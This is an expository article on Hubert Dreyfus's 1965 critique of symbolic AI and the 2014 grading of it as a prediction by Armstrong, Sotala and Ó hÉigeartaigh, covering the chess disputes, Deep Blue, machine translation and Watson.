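# Hubert Dreyfus's critique of AI, graded as a prediction by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2014

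## What Dreyfus predicted in 1965

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) reviewed five well-known forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the field. They found Dreyfus remarkably right about the AI programs of the day but overconfident about the limits of digital computers.

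### Dreyfus, RAND and symbolic AI

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1960 until he moved to Berkeley in 1968. According to the Harvard Department of Philosophy's *In Memoriam* (2017), he wrote his doctoral thesis on phenomenology, the school of philosophy that starts from a close description of how people experience the world. This was an unusual subject at Harvard in the 1950s, and an even more unusual background for someone who would dispute with engineers.

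According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), the quarrel began when Dreyfus's students told him that the computer had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete, because Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT was on the way to building a machine that could know and perceive. Dreyfus discussed this with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. RAND then hired him as a consultant to evaluate the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He gave a talk there in August 1964 and wrote it up as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in 1965 despite strong objections from Newell and Simon. An encyclopedia article, *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, adds that Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic, and held the paper back for a while before deciding that an unwelcome conclusion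 did not justify withholding it. Armstrong and colleagues graded this paper, not *What Computers Can't Do*, the longer book Dreyfus developed from it in 1972.

Dreyfus attacked what people now call symbolic AI. Its programs worked on explicit symbols by following rules that programmers wrote by hand. Brey explains that a program could process the symbol "dog" correctly from the symbol's form alone, without grasping what a dog is. Many programs also used heuristics, rules of thumb that let them skip most of the possibilities they could search. For instance, a chess program might ignore nearly every move that gives away the queen, which saves a lot of time but occasionally makes it miss the winning move.

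In a talk in November 1957, Simon said that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He also made four predictions for the next ten years, which Dreyfus quotes in full (pp. 3–4). Simon predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

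The predictions had two years left to run when Dreyfus wrote, and he proposed that the field meet in November 1967 to compare them with the facts. He had already checked one claim. A reviewer had hailed a computer's "new" proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300 (p. 5).

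### Early success, then stalling

Dreyfus surveyed four areas of AI and claimed that each had the same history of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" (p. 9), with bold claims in between.

Game playing had the best start. Arthur Samuel's checkers program played a fairly interesting game by 1955, and a later version beat a former Connecticut champion. Chess programs did less well. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board, and a year later an IBM program played two passable amateur games on a full board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw then announced their own chess program, and by 1959 a philosopher was telling a symposium that machines could play "a good game". In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the Newell, Shaw and Simon program in 35 moves in its last official match (p. 6). The only progress Dreyfus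 saw in the nine years since the Los Alamos program was that machines now played badly on a full board instead of a reduced one (p. 10).

The early success in problem solving was the Logic Theorist, another program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. In 1957 it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. Dreyfus plays down this result by noting that Hao Wang's program, which used no heuristics, proved all 52 in less than five minutes (p. 10). The Logic Theorist's successor, the General Problem Solver, could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river, but in 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program for school geometry, wrote in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting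 theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen (p. 12).

Dreyfus considered translation the clearest failure. Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, a program that replaced words one at a time, and enthusiasts concluded that good automatic translation was close. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on the research (p. 13). By 1963, Oettinger was calling the outlook "grim".

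Pattern recognition fits Dreyfus's account less well than the other areas do. He concedes that it had no simple early successes (p. 14), only some excellent narrow work, such as a program that transcribed Morse code sent by hand. He points instead to missed predictions. In 1957 one researcher promised that in about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and an early researcher in machine translation, later reported a more careful estimate of five years for a reliable print reader. Those five years had also passed by the time Dreyfus wrote (pp. 15–16).

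The survey rests on a fairly small literature. Papert's furious reply from MIT, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), complained that nearly all the experiments Dreyfus discussed came from early work already collected in anthologies, and that he never said how to measure progress, so nobody could tell stagnation from ordinary slow engineering. The complaint has some basis, since about a quarter of the 43 items in Dreyfus's bibliography are a 1963 anthology or chapters from it. The missed deadlines are harder to dismiss, because the researchers had set them themselves.

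### What people do that programs did not

Dreyfus thought work in all these areas had stalled because people get round the difficulties by handling information in ways that programs cannot. He named three such ways.

The first is fringe consciousness, which Dreyfus illustrates with Newell and Simon's recording of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that an opposing rook has no defender, then starts working through moves in which a pawn goes forward, a bishop retreats, and the queen gives check and wins the rook. Dreyfus calls this second stage "counting out", or going through the possibilities one by one (p. 20). Programs could do that, but the player first had to notice the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, and Dreyfus thought this left no room for checking every piece and its defenders first. If the player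 did the checking unconsciously, he asks, why switch to slow, conscious counting when the fast unconscious kind could have carried on to the best move (p. 23)?

His own explanation is that cues from all over the board steer the player's attention, although the player neither attends to them nor could list them. He compares this to looking at the front of a familiar house, which seems thicker than a facade because one is dimly aware of the rest of the house behind it (p. 22). The argument is suggestive, but Dreyfus dismisses one alternative, that the player examines all the pieces simultaneously, with only the word "Impossible!" (p. 20).

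Dreyfus illustrates essence/accident discrimination, the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what does not, by comparing GPS with a person working on the same logic exercise. One rule allowed the solver to drop either half of an "and" statement. The person handled both forms of the rule together, while GPS went through a separate cycle for each. Later the person saw that a step would undo an earlier one, and went back to correct the earlier step. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in GPS corresponded to this (pp. 25–26).

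They had also written a planning program, which solved a simplified version of a problem and then used the solution as a guide to the full one. To make it work, they divided the twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus points out that they made this division themselves, before the programming began (p. 28). The program searched only after they had supplied that insight. This is probably his best evidence, because it comes from his opponents' own account of what they had done, without relying on a theory of the mind.

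The last of the three is ambiguity tolerance, which means making a meaning only as precise as the situation needs. A listener doesn't need an exact distance to understand "Stand near me", which can mean pressing up close when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos (p. 34).

### "The box was in the pen"

Dreyfus borrowed the paper's most famous example from Bar-Hillel (pp. 32–33). In a short text, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translation program has to choose between them because most other languages use a different word for each.

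Grammar does not help, because the sentence has the same structure on both readings. A dictionary lists both meanings of "pen" but does not show which one applies here, and the neighbouring sentences do not mention writing or playpens. An English reader still gets it right immediately because they know roughly how big things are. They know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a fountain pen, which the text does not state.

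A programmer could give the program that fact. Bar-Hillel answered that other sentences would require different facts, so the program would need a universal encyclopedia. He called the idea of giving it one "utterly chimerical" and claimed that no "existing or imaginable" program could settle the meaning of "pen" here.

Dreyfus adds two arguments of his own. Even if the relevant facts were finite in number and a machine could store them all, neither a person nor a machine could search such a long list to interpret one sentence. And even a short list of cues would be useless without strict rules for applying them, whereas people's use of language is precise but doesn't follow strict rules (p. 33). Papert objected that the first argument treats checking every item in turn as the only way to search a long list, which any competent programmer knew was wrong. His objection is fair about search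 speed, but it doesn't explain how to decide which fact to look up.

Dreyfus thought "the only way" to get a computer to translate was "to program it to learn about the world" (p. 35), since understanding depends on facts about the world and on a sense of what speakers are doing, but he did not expect this to work. The one successful language-learning program he knew of learned to associate nonsense syllables, which he compared to conditioning a reflex. He argued that learning a real language already requires the human abilities that programs lack (pp. 35–37).

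Dreyfus thought people combine the same abilities when they recognise complex patterns. They can identify an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to one they consider typical, even when no list of shared features would pick out all the Cézannes (p. 44).

### The argument for a permanent limit

So far Dreyfus has offered a diagnosis of why programs had stalled, which leaves open the possibility that cleverer programs might succeed. He accepts that he has found "no way to fix a limit" to what clever heuristics might achieve (p. 65), so in the last part of the paper he turns from how programs process information to what information they can receive at all. He argues that a digital computer accepts only separate and unambiguous items, and that everyday life does not come in that form.

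Dreyfus illustrates the problem with a bet on a horse. The horse's age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to go on, and a machine restricted to those might beat the average handicapper. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner, and such possibilities are endless. The machine will never finish if it examines them all, but if it ignores them it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race (p. 68). A second program to pick out the relevant facts would not help, because it would need its own way of telling relevant from irrelevant, and so on until a programmer supplies the distinction (pp. 70–71).

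Defining terms by their context leads to a circle as well as a regress. In chess, whether a piece is in "danger" depends on what defends it, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is coming, and those notions eventually have to be defined in terms of danger (pp. 72–73). A human player avoids the circle by making "danger" only as exact as the current move requires.

All of this describes symbolic AI well, but Dreyfus quickly extends it to every possible program on a digital computer. He says the digital computer "by definition" lacks ambiguity tolerance (p. 74), which is a much larger claim, since his evidence concerned only one style of programming.

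### The forecast

Dreyfus then sorts intelligent activities into four areas in a table (p. 76). His forecasts are in the surrounding text (pp. 75–77), and the version below combines them with the table. A branch of mathematics is "decidable" if a mechanical procedure can settle every statement in it, and "undecidable" otherwise.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
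|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| II. Non-formal | Depends on meaning and context that are not explicit | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | "totally intractable" |
| III. Simple formal | Explicit rules, manageable calculation | Nim, checkers, theorems in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Programmable |
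| IV. Complex formal | Explicit rules, unmanageable calculation | Chess, go, theorems in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Amenable "to only a small extent" |

The forecast includes no dates. It is also not quite consistent, because Dreyfus says in his summary that significant developments in both areas II and IV must wait for "computers of an entirely different sort" (p. iii), which sounds more pessimistic about chess than "a small extent" does. In a perceptive footnote, he reports that wherever anyone had compared a heuristic program with a non-heuristic one for the same job, including chess, the non-heuristic program had done as well or better (p. 79).

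### How firmly he meant it

Dreyfus's confidence that AI is near a limit varies from page to page. On pp. 63–64 he writes that "only experimentation can determine" how far faster machines, better programming languages and clever heuristics can push the frontier, and that the recent slowdown and the failed predictions suggest "the boundary may be near". On p. 65 he is certain that a boundary exists but not how far away it is ("near or far off, there does exist a boundary"). By p. 84 he has dropped the "may", writing that current difficulties suggest that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". Yet in the pages between, he mostly argues that a limit exists and offers little new evidence about where it lies.

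Papert, though hostile, gave the most useful guide to what Dreyfus was predicting. He separated three claims: that there is some limit in principle, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay only a little beyond what programs could already do. One of these can prove right while another proves wrong. Papert added that a limit has no bearing on research until someone says where it is. Later summaries tend to blur the differences between the claims. Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, says Dreyfus replied to the enthusiasts that "it couldn't be done", first in the 1965 paper and then in the 1972 book. Much of the paper is less categorical than that. On chess, Dreyfus called one of his objections "only a practical objection" (p. 68) and another potentially "a matter of principle" (p. 73), and readers have disagreed ever since about what he meant to rule out.

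Dreyfus's largest hedge was his concession that there was every reason to suppose the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry. He accepted that if mathematics can describe those processes, a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate them, and so could in principle carry out all human information processing (p. 59). He denied that this would show that people think in discrete steps, since solving the equations for a chemical solution as it settles does not mean that the solution is doing arithmetic (p. 60). He also thought the possibility useless in practice, because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long (p. 62). Still, the concession means that his case against digital computers rests partly on feasibility, which depends on the computing power available. Papert found it extraordinary that Dreyfus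 drew conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines" of the first decade and never considered what a million times the capacity might do.

### What he told the field to do

The paper closes (pp. 82–85) by advising that, in the short run, people and computers should work together, each doing what the other did badly. A chess player who spotted the interesting part of the board and let a machine work through the possible moves from there "would be a formidable opponent" (p. 82). A translator could use a mechanical dictionary. Once a person had structured a problem, such as how to allocate work in a machine shop, a computer could fill in the details.

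Dreyfus thought researchers could for now do "nothing directly" toward intelligent machines (p. 85). He wanted them to study the human forms of information processing instead and, in the long run, to look for nondigital machines, of which the brain was the only existing prototype. To suggest what such a machine might be like, he quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had asked for a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" (p. 75).

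The alchemists of the title made the opposite choice. They distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and, encouraged by that success, spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus acknowledged that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy for chemistry and then for nuclear physics (p. 86).

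## What happened by 2013, and the dispute over chess

Less than two years after Dreyfus's paper came out, a program at his own university beat him at chess. By 2013 programs had also beaten the world chess champion and the best players of a television quiz show, and millions of people were using machine translation. The graders could use all of these results to judge his predictions. The chess results also started a long argument about what Dreyfus had predicted.

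### MacHack

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, began writing MacHack VI in November 1966. According to billwall's *MacHack Attack*, he added fifty heuristics from his own knowledge of chess to an older MIT program. MacHack considered only moves that looked plausible: fifteen for itself, fifteen replies to each, then nine more moves and nine replies to each. Dreyfus expected this kind of search-pruning program to make little progress.

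Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack in 1967. Dreyfus was losing when he found a move that threatened the program's queen. MacHack kept giving check until it could force an exchange of queens, and it later checkmated him in the middle of the board. Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". Dreyfus described himself as a rank amateur, but *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, calls that too generous and describes him as a beginner, so beating him proved little about the program's strength.

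MacHack's tournament record is better evidence. In its first tournament, in January 1967, it drew one game and lost four, for a provisional rating of 1239, according to a contemporary report reprinted by the blog Chess for All Ages (2017). The average for American tournament players was around 1500. billwall puts MacHack at 1493 by the end of 1967 and 1529 a year later, and Jonathan Schaeffer, in an article for ChessBase, quotes Greenblatt recalling a rating of 1523. Kuck (1968), reviewing Greenblatt's paper in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, called MacHack the first program to play "a creditable amateur tournament game".

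Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. That was roughly true at the time, although according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, an MIT program that he left out of his survey had beaten amateurs by 1962. After MacHack, the claim was plainly out of date.

### From club player to world champion

Progress after MacHack was fairly steady. *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, a 1988 article in *AI Magazine*, gives the ratings. In the 1970s a program from Northwestern University rose from about 1600 to about 1900, mostly when it moved to a faster computer. Belle, a machine built specially for chess, became a master in the early 1980s with a rating of 2203. Hitech reached 2405 in July 1988. By the article's calculation, the best rating had risen by about 45 points a year since MacHack, and a computer would be world champion by 1998 if that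 rate continued.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, so the extrapolation was off by only a year. Simon's prediction was thirty years too early. The match was close, at 3½ to 2½. Kasparov's adviser Frederic Friedel told The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer the next day that Kasparov had cracked under the pressure and resigned the second game in a position that his team later found to be a draw. But programs kept improving, and in 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2.

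To choose a move, Deep Blue first looked for the position in its opening book, a prepared list of a few thousand positions with recommended moves. If the position wasn't there, it consulted an "extended book", which its designers had extracted from 700,000 grandmaster games. For positions from roughly the first thirty moves of those games, the extended book scored each move by how often grandmasters had played it, how strong and how recent those players were, and how well they had done. A move with a high score got a bonus of at most half a pawn. Deep Blue then searched about 200 million positions a second, scored them with a formula, and added the bonuses. If a bonus was unusually large, Deep Blue could play the move without searching.

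In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue took nine moves from the opening book and the next eight directly from the extended book. The two moves after that got small bonuses. Then Kasparov played a new move, and Deep Blue had to rely on its search for the rest of the game.

Deep Blue won mainly by counting out moves at a speed Dreyfus had not considered, which is unlike a human player noticing an undefended rook. His footnote about non-heuristic programs doing as well as heuristic ones or better had pointed in the right direction, but he did not conclude that faster computers might reach the top level of chess without any fringe consciousness.

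### People playing with computers

For the short run, Dreyfus advised letting a person find the interesting part of the board and a machine work out the details. Kasparov tried something close to this in 1998, when he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had apparently cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

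In 2005 an online tournament let people and programs enter in any combination. Two American amateurs running three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their main skill was choosing which positions the programs should examine more deeply and comparing different programs' recommendations. This fits the advice quite well, except that the person guiding the programs did not have to be a strong player.

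Mixed teams of people and chess programs were still competitive around 2013, but by the later 2010s there was little sign that a person could improve on the best program's play at normal speeds. Nobody has established when the person stopped adding anything. Dreyfus had proposed the partnership as a short-run measure, but it lasted several decades.

### Translation and Watson

Machine translation at first went much as Dreyfus expected. In 1966 a committee advising the American government found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding ended. Rule-based systems remained in use for narrow tasks such as translating weather bulletins.

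Around 1990, researchers at IBM tried a different method. They gave a program a large collection of texts that people had translated, such as the records of the Canadian parliament, and had it estimate how likely each word in one language was to correspond to each word in the other. Later systems did the same for whole phrases. To translate a new sentence, the program looked for the combination that best matched both the original and the usual patterns of the target language. Google launched a free service of this type in 2006, and by 2012 more than 200 million people were using it every month.

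Machine translation in 2013 was often good enough to give the gist of a foreign web page but not to publish without correction. Dreyfus had called the translation of natural language "totally intractable" for digital computers. He still looked right in 2013 if he meant translation as good as a competent person's, but he was wrong if he meant that computers would never produce useful translations.

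Dreyfus put riddles in the same category of his table. In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat the two most successful champions of *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show whose clues are full of puns and indirect hints. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one by many methods, and combined the scores using weights learned from old clues. It buzzed in only when its best answer's combined score was high enough. It finished with $77,147, against its opponents' $24,000 and $21,600.

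Watson famously answered "Toronto" to a clue about a city's two airports under the heading "U.S. Cities". A human contestant would have known that the heading ruled Toronto out, but Watson had learned to treat headings as weak evidence, because on *Jeopardy!* they often are. Dreyfus had described this kind of failure to tell what matters from what doesn't. Watson still won easily, though answering quiz clues is far from holding a conversation.

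### What Dreyfus had said about chess

In his 1968 memo, Papert headed one section "Computers Can't Play Chess" and the next "Nor Can Dreyfus". He reported that SIGART, the newsletter of a computing society's AI group, had printed the MacHack game with a single comment from the 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that this was a statement of fact, not a prediction. The full sentence supports him. It begins with "Still", which the newsletter left out, and includes Dreyfus's remark that the world championship was only two years away (p. 10).

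Papert had a better objection, however. Dreyfus had said that "significant developments" in areas such as chess must wait for a different sort of computer. If MacHack was a significant development, his way of locating the boundary of what existing kinds of computer could do had failed almost immediately. If it wasn't, because it was no champion and did not think like a person, then Dreyfus had ruled out much less than he seemed to, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. Pointing out that Dreyfus's sentence was in the present tense does not answer this objection.

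The prediction attributed to Dreyfus grew steadily bolder in press reports. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, found that in 1966 the *New Yorker* reported Dreyfus as saying that computers "can't, and won't" win the chess championship, which could have meant never or just not by 1967, Simon's deadline. By 1997 *Newsweek* reported that he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. On The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, the day after Deep Blue's victory, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus replied, "I never said that computers couldn't play chess." He added that he had called chess a formal game "from the beginning", and that computers could in principle play it at world-champion level.

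Martin and Williams checked both sides of the dispute against Dreyfus's 1965 text. They traced the claim about a ten-year-old to his report of a novice's win over a chess program in 1960, which later writers had turned into a claim about all future computers.

They also found that Dreyfus allowed for computer chess in principle. He wrote that a digital computer can in principle always solve a problem "provided the data and the rules of transformation are explicit" (p. 70), and he treated chess as a completely defined system (p. 69). Yet his table lists chess and go as "uncomputable games" (p. 76). Martin and Williams take "uncomputable" to mean uncomputable in practice, and reconstruct his reasoning as a process of elimination.

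One way to compute a game is to follow every possible line of play to the end, which is hopeless for chess because it has at least 10¹²⁰ possible games by Shannon's estimate. Another is to use a mathematical shortcut. Nobody has found one for chess, but there is one for nim, a game in which players take turns removing any number of matches from one row and whoever takes the last match wins. The player writes the size of each row in binary and adds the columns without carrying, so that two 1s in a column cancel out. A player who always leaves a total of zero will win. With rows of three, four and five matches, the total is two, and removing two matches from the row of three brings it to zero.

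That left heuristics, which Dreyfus also thought would fail. Much of an expert's skill lies in knowing when to break these rules of thumb, and he doubted that anyone could write that skill down as more rules.

Martin and Williams object that this list leaves out a method used by Deep Blue. Its extended book drew directly on moves grandmasters had played, so nobody had to turn their skill into rules. The idea is useful, but chess is a poor example of it. The book's bonuses for these moves were small and applied only early in the game, and Belle and Hitech had reached master strength before Deep Blue's designers introduced the extended book in 1991. Statistical translation is a much better example because it depended on stored human decisions throughout.

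The more important omission for chess was the method of searching a fixed number of moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions, rather than searching to the end of the game. Dreyfus knew this method, since he used it to explain why checkers programs played well (p. 19). Papert pointed out that the two games differ here only in degree, with roughly seven legal moves per position in checkers and thirty in chess. Faster computers and better search methods were able to narrow that gap.

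Pages 67–74 of the 1965 paper support Martin and Williams only in part. Dreyfus says there that a machine could in principle calculate the whole of chess, but no real computer could finish that exhaustive calculation. Heuristic programs discard some moves, so he concludes that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot" (p. 67). He also argues that the circular definition of "danger" would leave such a program either playing crudely or unable to play at all (p. 74). He hedges a little, though, saying it is "not clear" how complete the definitions must be for good or even mediocre chess (p. 73).

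In 1997 he explained Deep Blue's win by saying that a fast enough computer can run through enough of the possibilities. That is harder to reconcile with an earlier page from 1965, which says that "we cannot run through all the branching possibilities even far enough" to judge which ones are promising (p. 19). Perhaps he was thinking only of the computers of the day, but he didn't say that faster ones would change this. He never claimed that computers could not play chess at all, and the story about the ten-year-old is a myth. But the champion he had allowed for "from the beginning" was a machine that nobody could build, and most readers in 1965 would have expected digital computers to stay weak at chess after reading him.

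### How the forecast changed

The graders refused to consider later reinterpretations, but Dreyfus kept revising his position. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) kept the four areas but reordered them, and still listed chess among the uncomputable games. It called the complex formal area partly programmable, slightly milder than the earlier "to only a small extent", and kept "totally intractable" for the non-formal area. A review in The New York Review of Books questioned whether Dreyfus had explained anything by saying that computers cannot tell the essential from the inessential. The reviewer argued that solving a complex problem already consists in making that distinction, so Dreyfus was only repeating that computers could not solve such problems.

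In a new introduction to the 1979 edition, Dreyfus discussed the programs of the 1970s, including one by Terry Winograd that followed English instructions about a small world of toy blocks. He argued that success in such isolated worlds would not amount to an understanding of the everyday world. In the 1992 edition, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he called symbolic AI a "degenerating research program".

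Dreyfus was more open to neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In their 1988 essay "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain", Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued that the field had abandoned networks too early and should try them where rules had failed. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs, a human-like body and much of the brain's structure. They concluded that networks and symbolic programs alike "still have a very long way to go". Hubert's openness to networks was a real change from 1965, when he had said that progress needed a different sort of machine, because researchers mostly ran their networks on ordinary digital computers.

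By 1997 Dreyfus judged whether computers could do a task mainly by whether it could be separated from the rest of life. He said on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer that "the computer will always beat people" where "brute force meaningless calculation" is possible. But he said computers had "always behaved miserably" where relevance and meaning in concrete situations matter, and he saw no reason to think Deep Blue's win would change this. He argued that people make sense of the world partly through having bodies, for instance in finding it easier to move forward than backward. Dennett agreed that real intelligence needs a body, and mentioned that he was working with colleagues at MIT on a humanoid robot called Cog. He asked Dreyfus to name in advance a few tasks that Cog would never be able to do.

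## How the 2014 paper graded the predictions

Dennett wanted Dreyfus to commit to claims that later events could test, and Armstrong and colleagues looked for such claims in the 1965 paper. They counted any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including conditional claims and claims that something is impossible. An impossibility claim qualifies because it rules out some futures, just as the law of conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines. They could therefore grade Dreyfus even though he had given no dates.

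### Types and methods of prediction

The graders sorted predictions into four types. Timelines give dates for milestones, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. Scenarios describe what would follow if certain conditions held, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI became cheap and easy to copy. Plans are claims that a particular project would succeed, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it. Issues and metastatements are claims about obstacles to some or all approaches to AI, or about the field as a whole. The graders put Dreyfus's paper in this last group.

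They also listed six methods of reaching a prediction:

- causal models, which work from whatever produces the outcome
- non-causal models, which extend a trend without explaining it
- the outside view, which predicts a case from the record of cases judged to be similar
- philosophical arguments
- expert judgement
- non-expert judgement

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Dreyfus's critique three labels: outside view, philosophical argument and non-expert judgement. They did not match the labels to passages, but the outside view is clearly his survey of the field, in which he found early success followed by trouble in most areas. The philosophical argument is his account of what people do that programs cannot. Non-expert judgement must cover the rest, including his step from the programs of 1965 to all digital computers.

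### The rules

The graders tried to find the most reasonable testable version of each claim, without strengthening or weakening it. They judged the original text because people tend to remember their own forecasts as better than they were. They therefore disregarded Dreyfus's later statement that he had never claimed AI's achievements were impossible.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether a prediction came true and whether a sensible reader should have believed it when it appeared. To answer the second question, they tried to set aside everything that had happened since.

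Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave non-experts no leeway. A reader may have some reason to trust an expert's trained judgement to fill a gap in an argument, but has no such reason to trust a non-expert's. Ideally, the assessor would not know who the author was. Otherwise, the three suggested that the assessor imagine that the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber had written the prediction, and check that this did not change the assessment.

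Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not give Dreyfus's predictions a score, but they did score another of their five cases, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009. They split the forecasts into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments in total. The results depended heavily on who did the grading. The volunteers judged 42% of the statements they assessed to be true or weakly true, while reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned himself gave him 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another.

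The graders judged Dreyfus in a few paragraphs of reasoning, without a list of statements or outside assessors. Readers can check the grade only by going through those reasons. By contrast, the graders extracted three numbered predictions for the philosopher John Searle and marked each one, even though his Chinese room argument sets no limit on what computers can do.

### The verdict

The graders gave Dreyfus credit for a long list of points:

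- He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, with decent chess computers still a long way off.
- He saw a nearly universal cycle in AI of success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment.
- He recognised how ambiguous human language is and claimed that computers could not deal with it.
- He noted the importance of context, and of unconscious processes in recognising objects.
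- He saw that people and computers work in very different ways, and criticised the use of computational models to analyse human behaviour.
- He argued that philosophical ideas about language and classification mattered to AI research.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh called all these "astoundingly prescient predictions" and said Dreyfus was often "right for the right reasons". But several are not predictions by their own definition. That people recognise objects partly through unconscious processes is a claim about people, and it would be just as true if AI had succeeded by 1970. Only the first three points contain much about what AI would or would not do. The others are better described as his reasons for the forecast. Good reasons deserve some credit, but counting them as predictions makes his record look longer than it was.

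Armstrong and colleagues mainly criticized Dreyfus for pushing his predictions to extremes. They quoted his statement that "the boundary may be near" and his advice to look to nondigital machines. They contrasted these with what digital computers could do by March 2013, when they submitted the paper: beat anyone at chess, translate most passages at least understandably, and win at *Jeopardy!*. Dreyfus had also failed to foresee that researchers would find new methods to get round the problems he described. The graders treated his distrust of heuristics as a minor error. They concluded that even the best predictors are prone to overconfidence.

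Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not grade Dreyfus on his tone, though they thought it had reduced his influence. They quoted Daniel Crevier, who wrote in a 1993 history of AI that the field might have acted on some of Dreyfus's comments much earlier if he had put them less aggressively. This is plausible, but neither the quotation nor the case study contains evidence for it.

### Should readers in 1965 have believed him?

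The graders thought readers in 1965 had good reasons to doubt Dreyfus. He was an outsider dogmatically contradicting experts, and philosophy had contributed little to AI apart from logic. His claims about minds and machines seemed plausible, but they rested mainly on his own judgement. In his favour, he seemed to know the field well, and much of what he said about human thinking was testable. The graders did not think this was enough to make a reader take his side.

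This seems too harsh on the part of the paper that used the outside view. Readers didn't need to trust Dreyfus's judgement to compare the promises with the results and see that Gelernter's three years had passed without interesting theorems in number theory.

The graders also said that outsiders' predictions are "most often in error". The section they cite for this gives reasons for distrusting outsiders but no count of their errors. In their data on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the graders found no evidence that experts' predictions differed from non-experts'. The standard deviation, excluding dates after 2100, was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Dreyfus gave no date, so these figures do not apply to him directly, but they make his outsider status a weaker reason for dismissing him.

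### The contrast with Dartmouth

The graders mainly compare Dreyfus's critique with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the proposal in 1955. They expected ten people working for two months to make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

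The graders found the Dartmouth proposal surprisingly good. It broke the problem into parts, recognised that exhaustive search is inefficient, and built on earlier work. Some of the researchers who wrote it had built working computers or programming languages, so they knew from experience what computers could do. The graders suggested that these researchers were also implicitly taking an outside view, since they had solved hard problems before by starting from simple models, and the problems in the proposal looked similar. The graders concluded that the proposal should, by any reasonable measure, have been more accurate than Dreyfus, but that the reality was "completely opposite".

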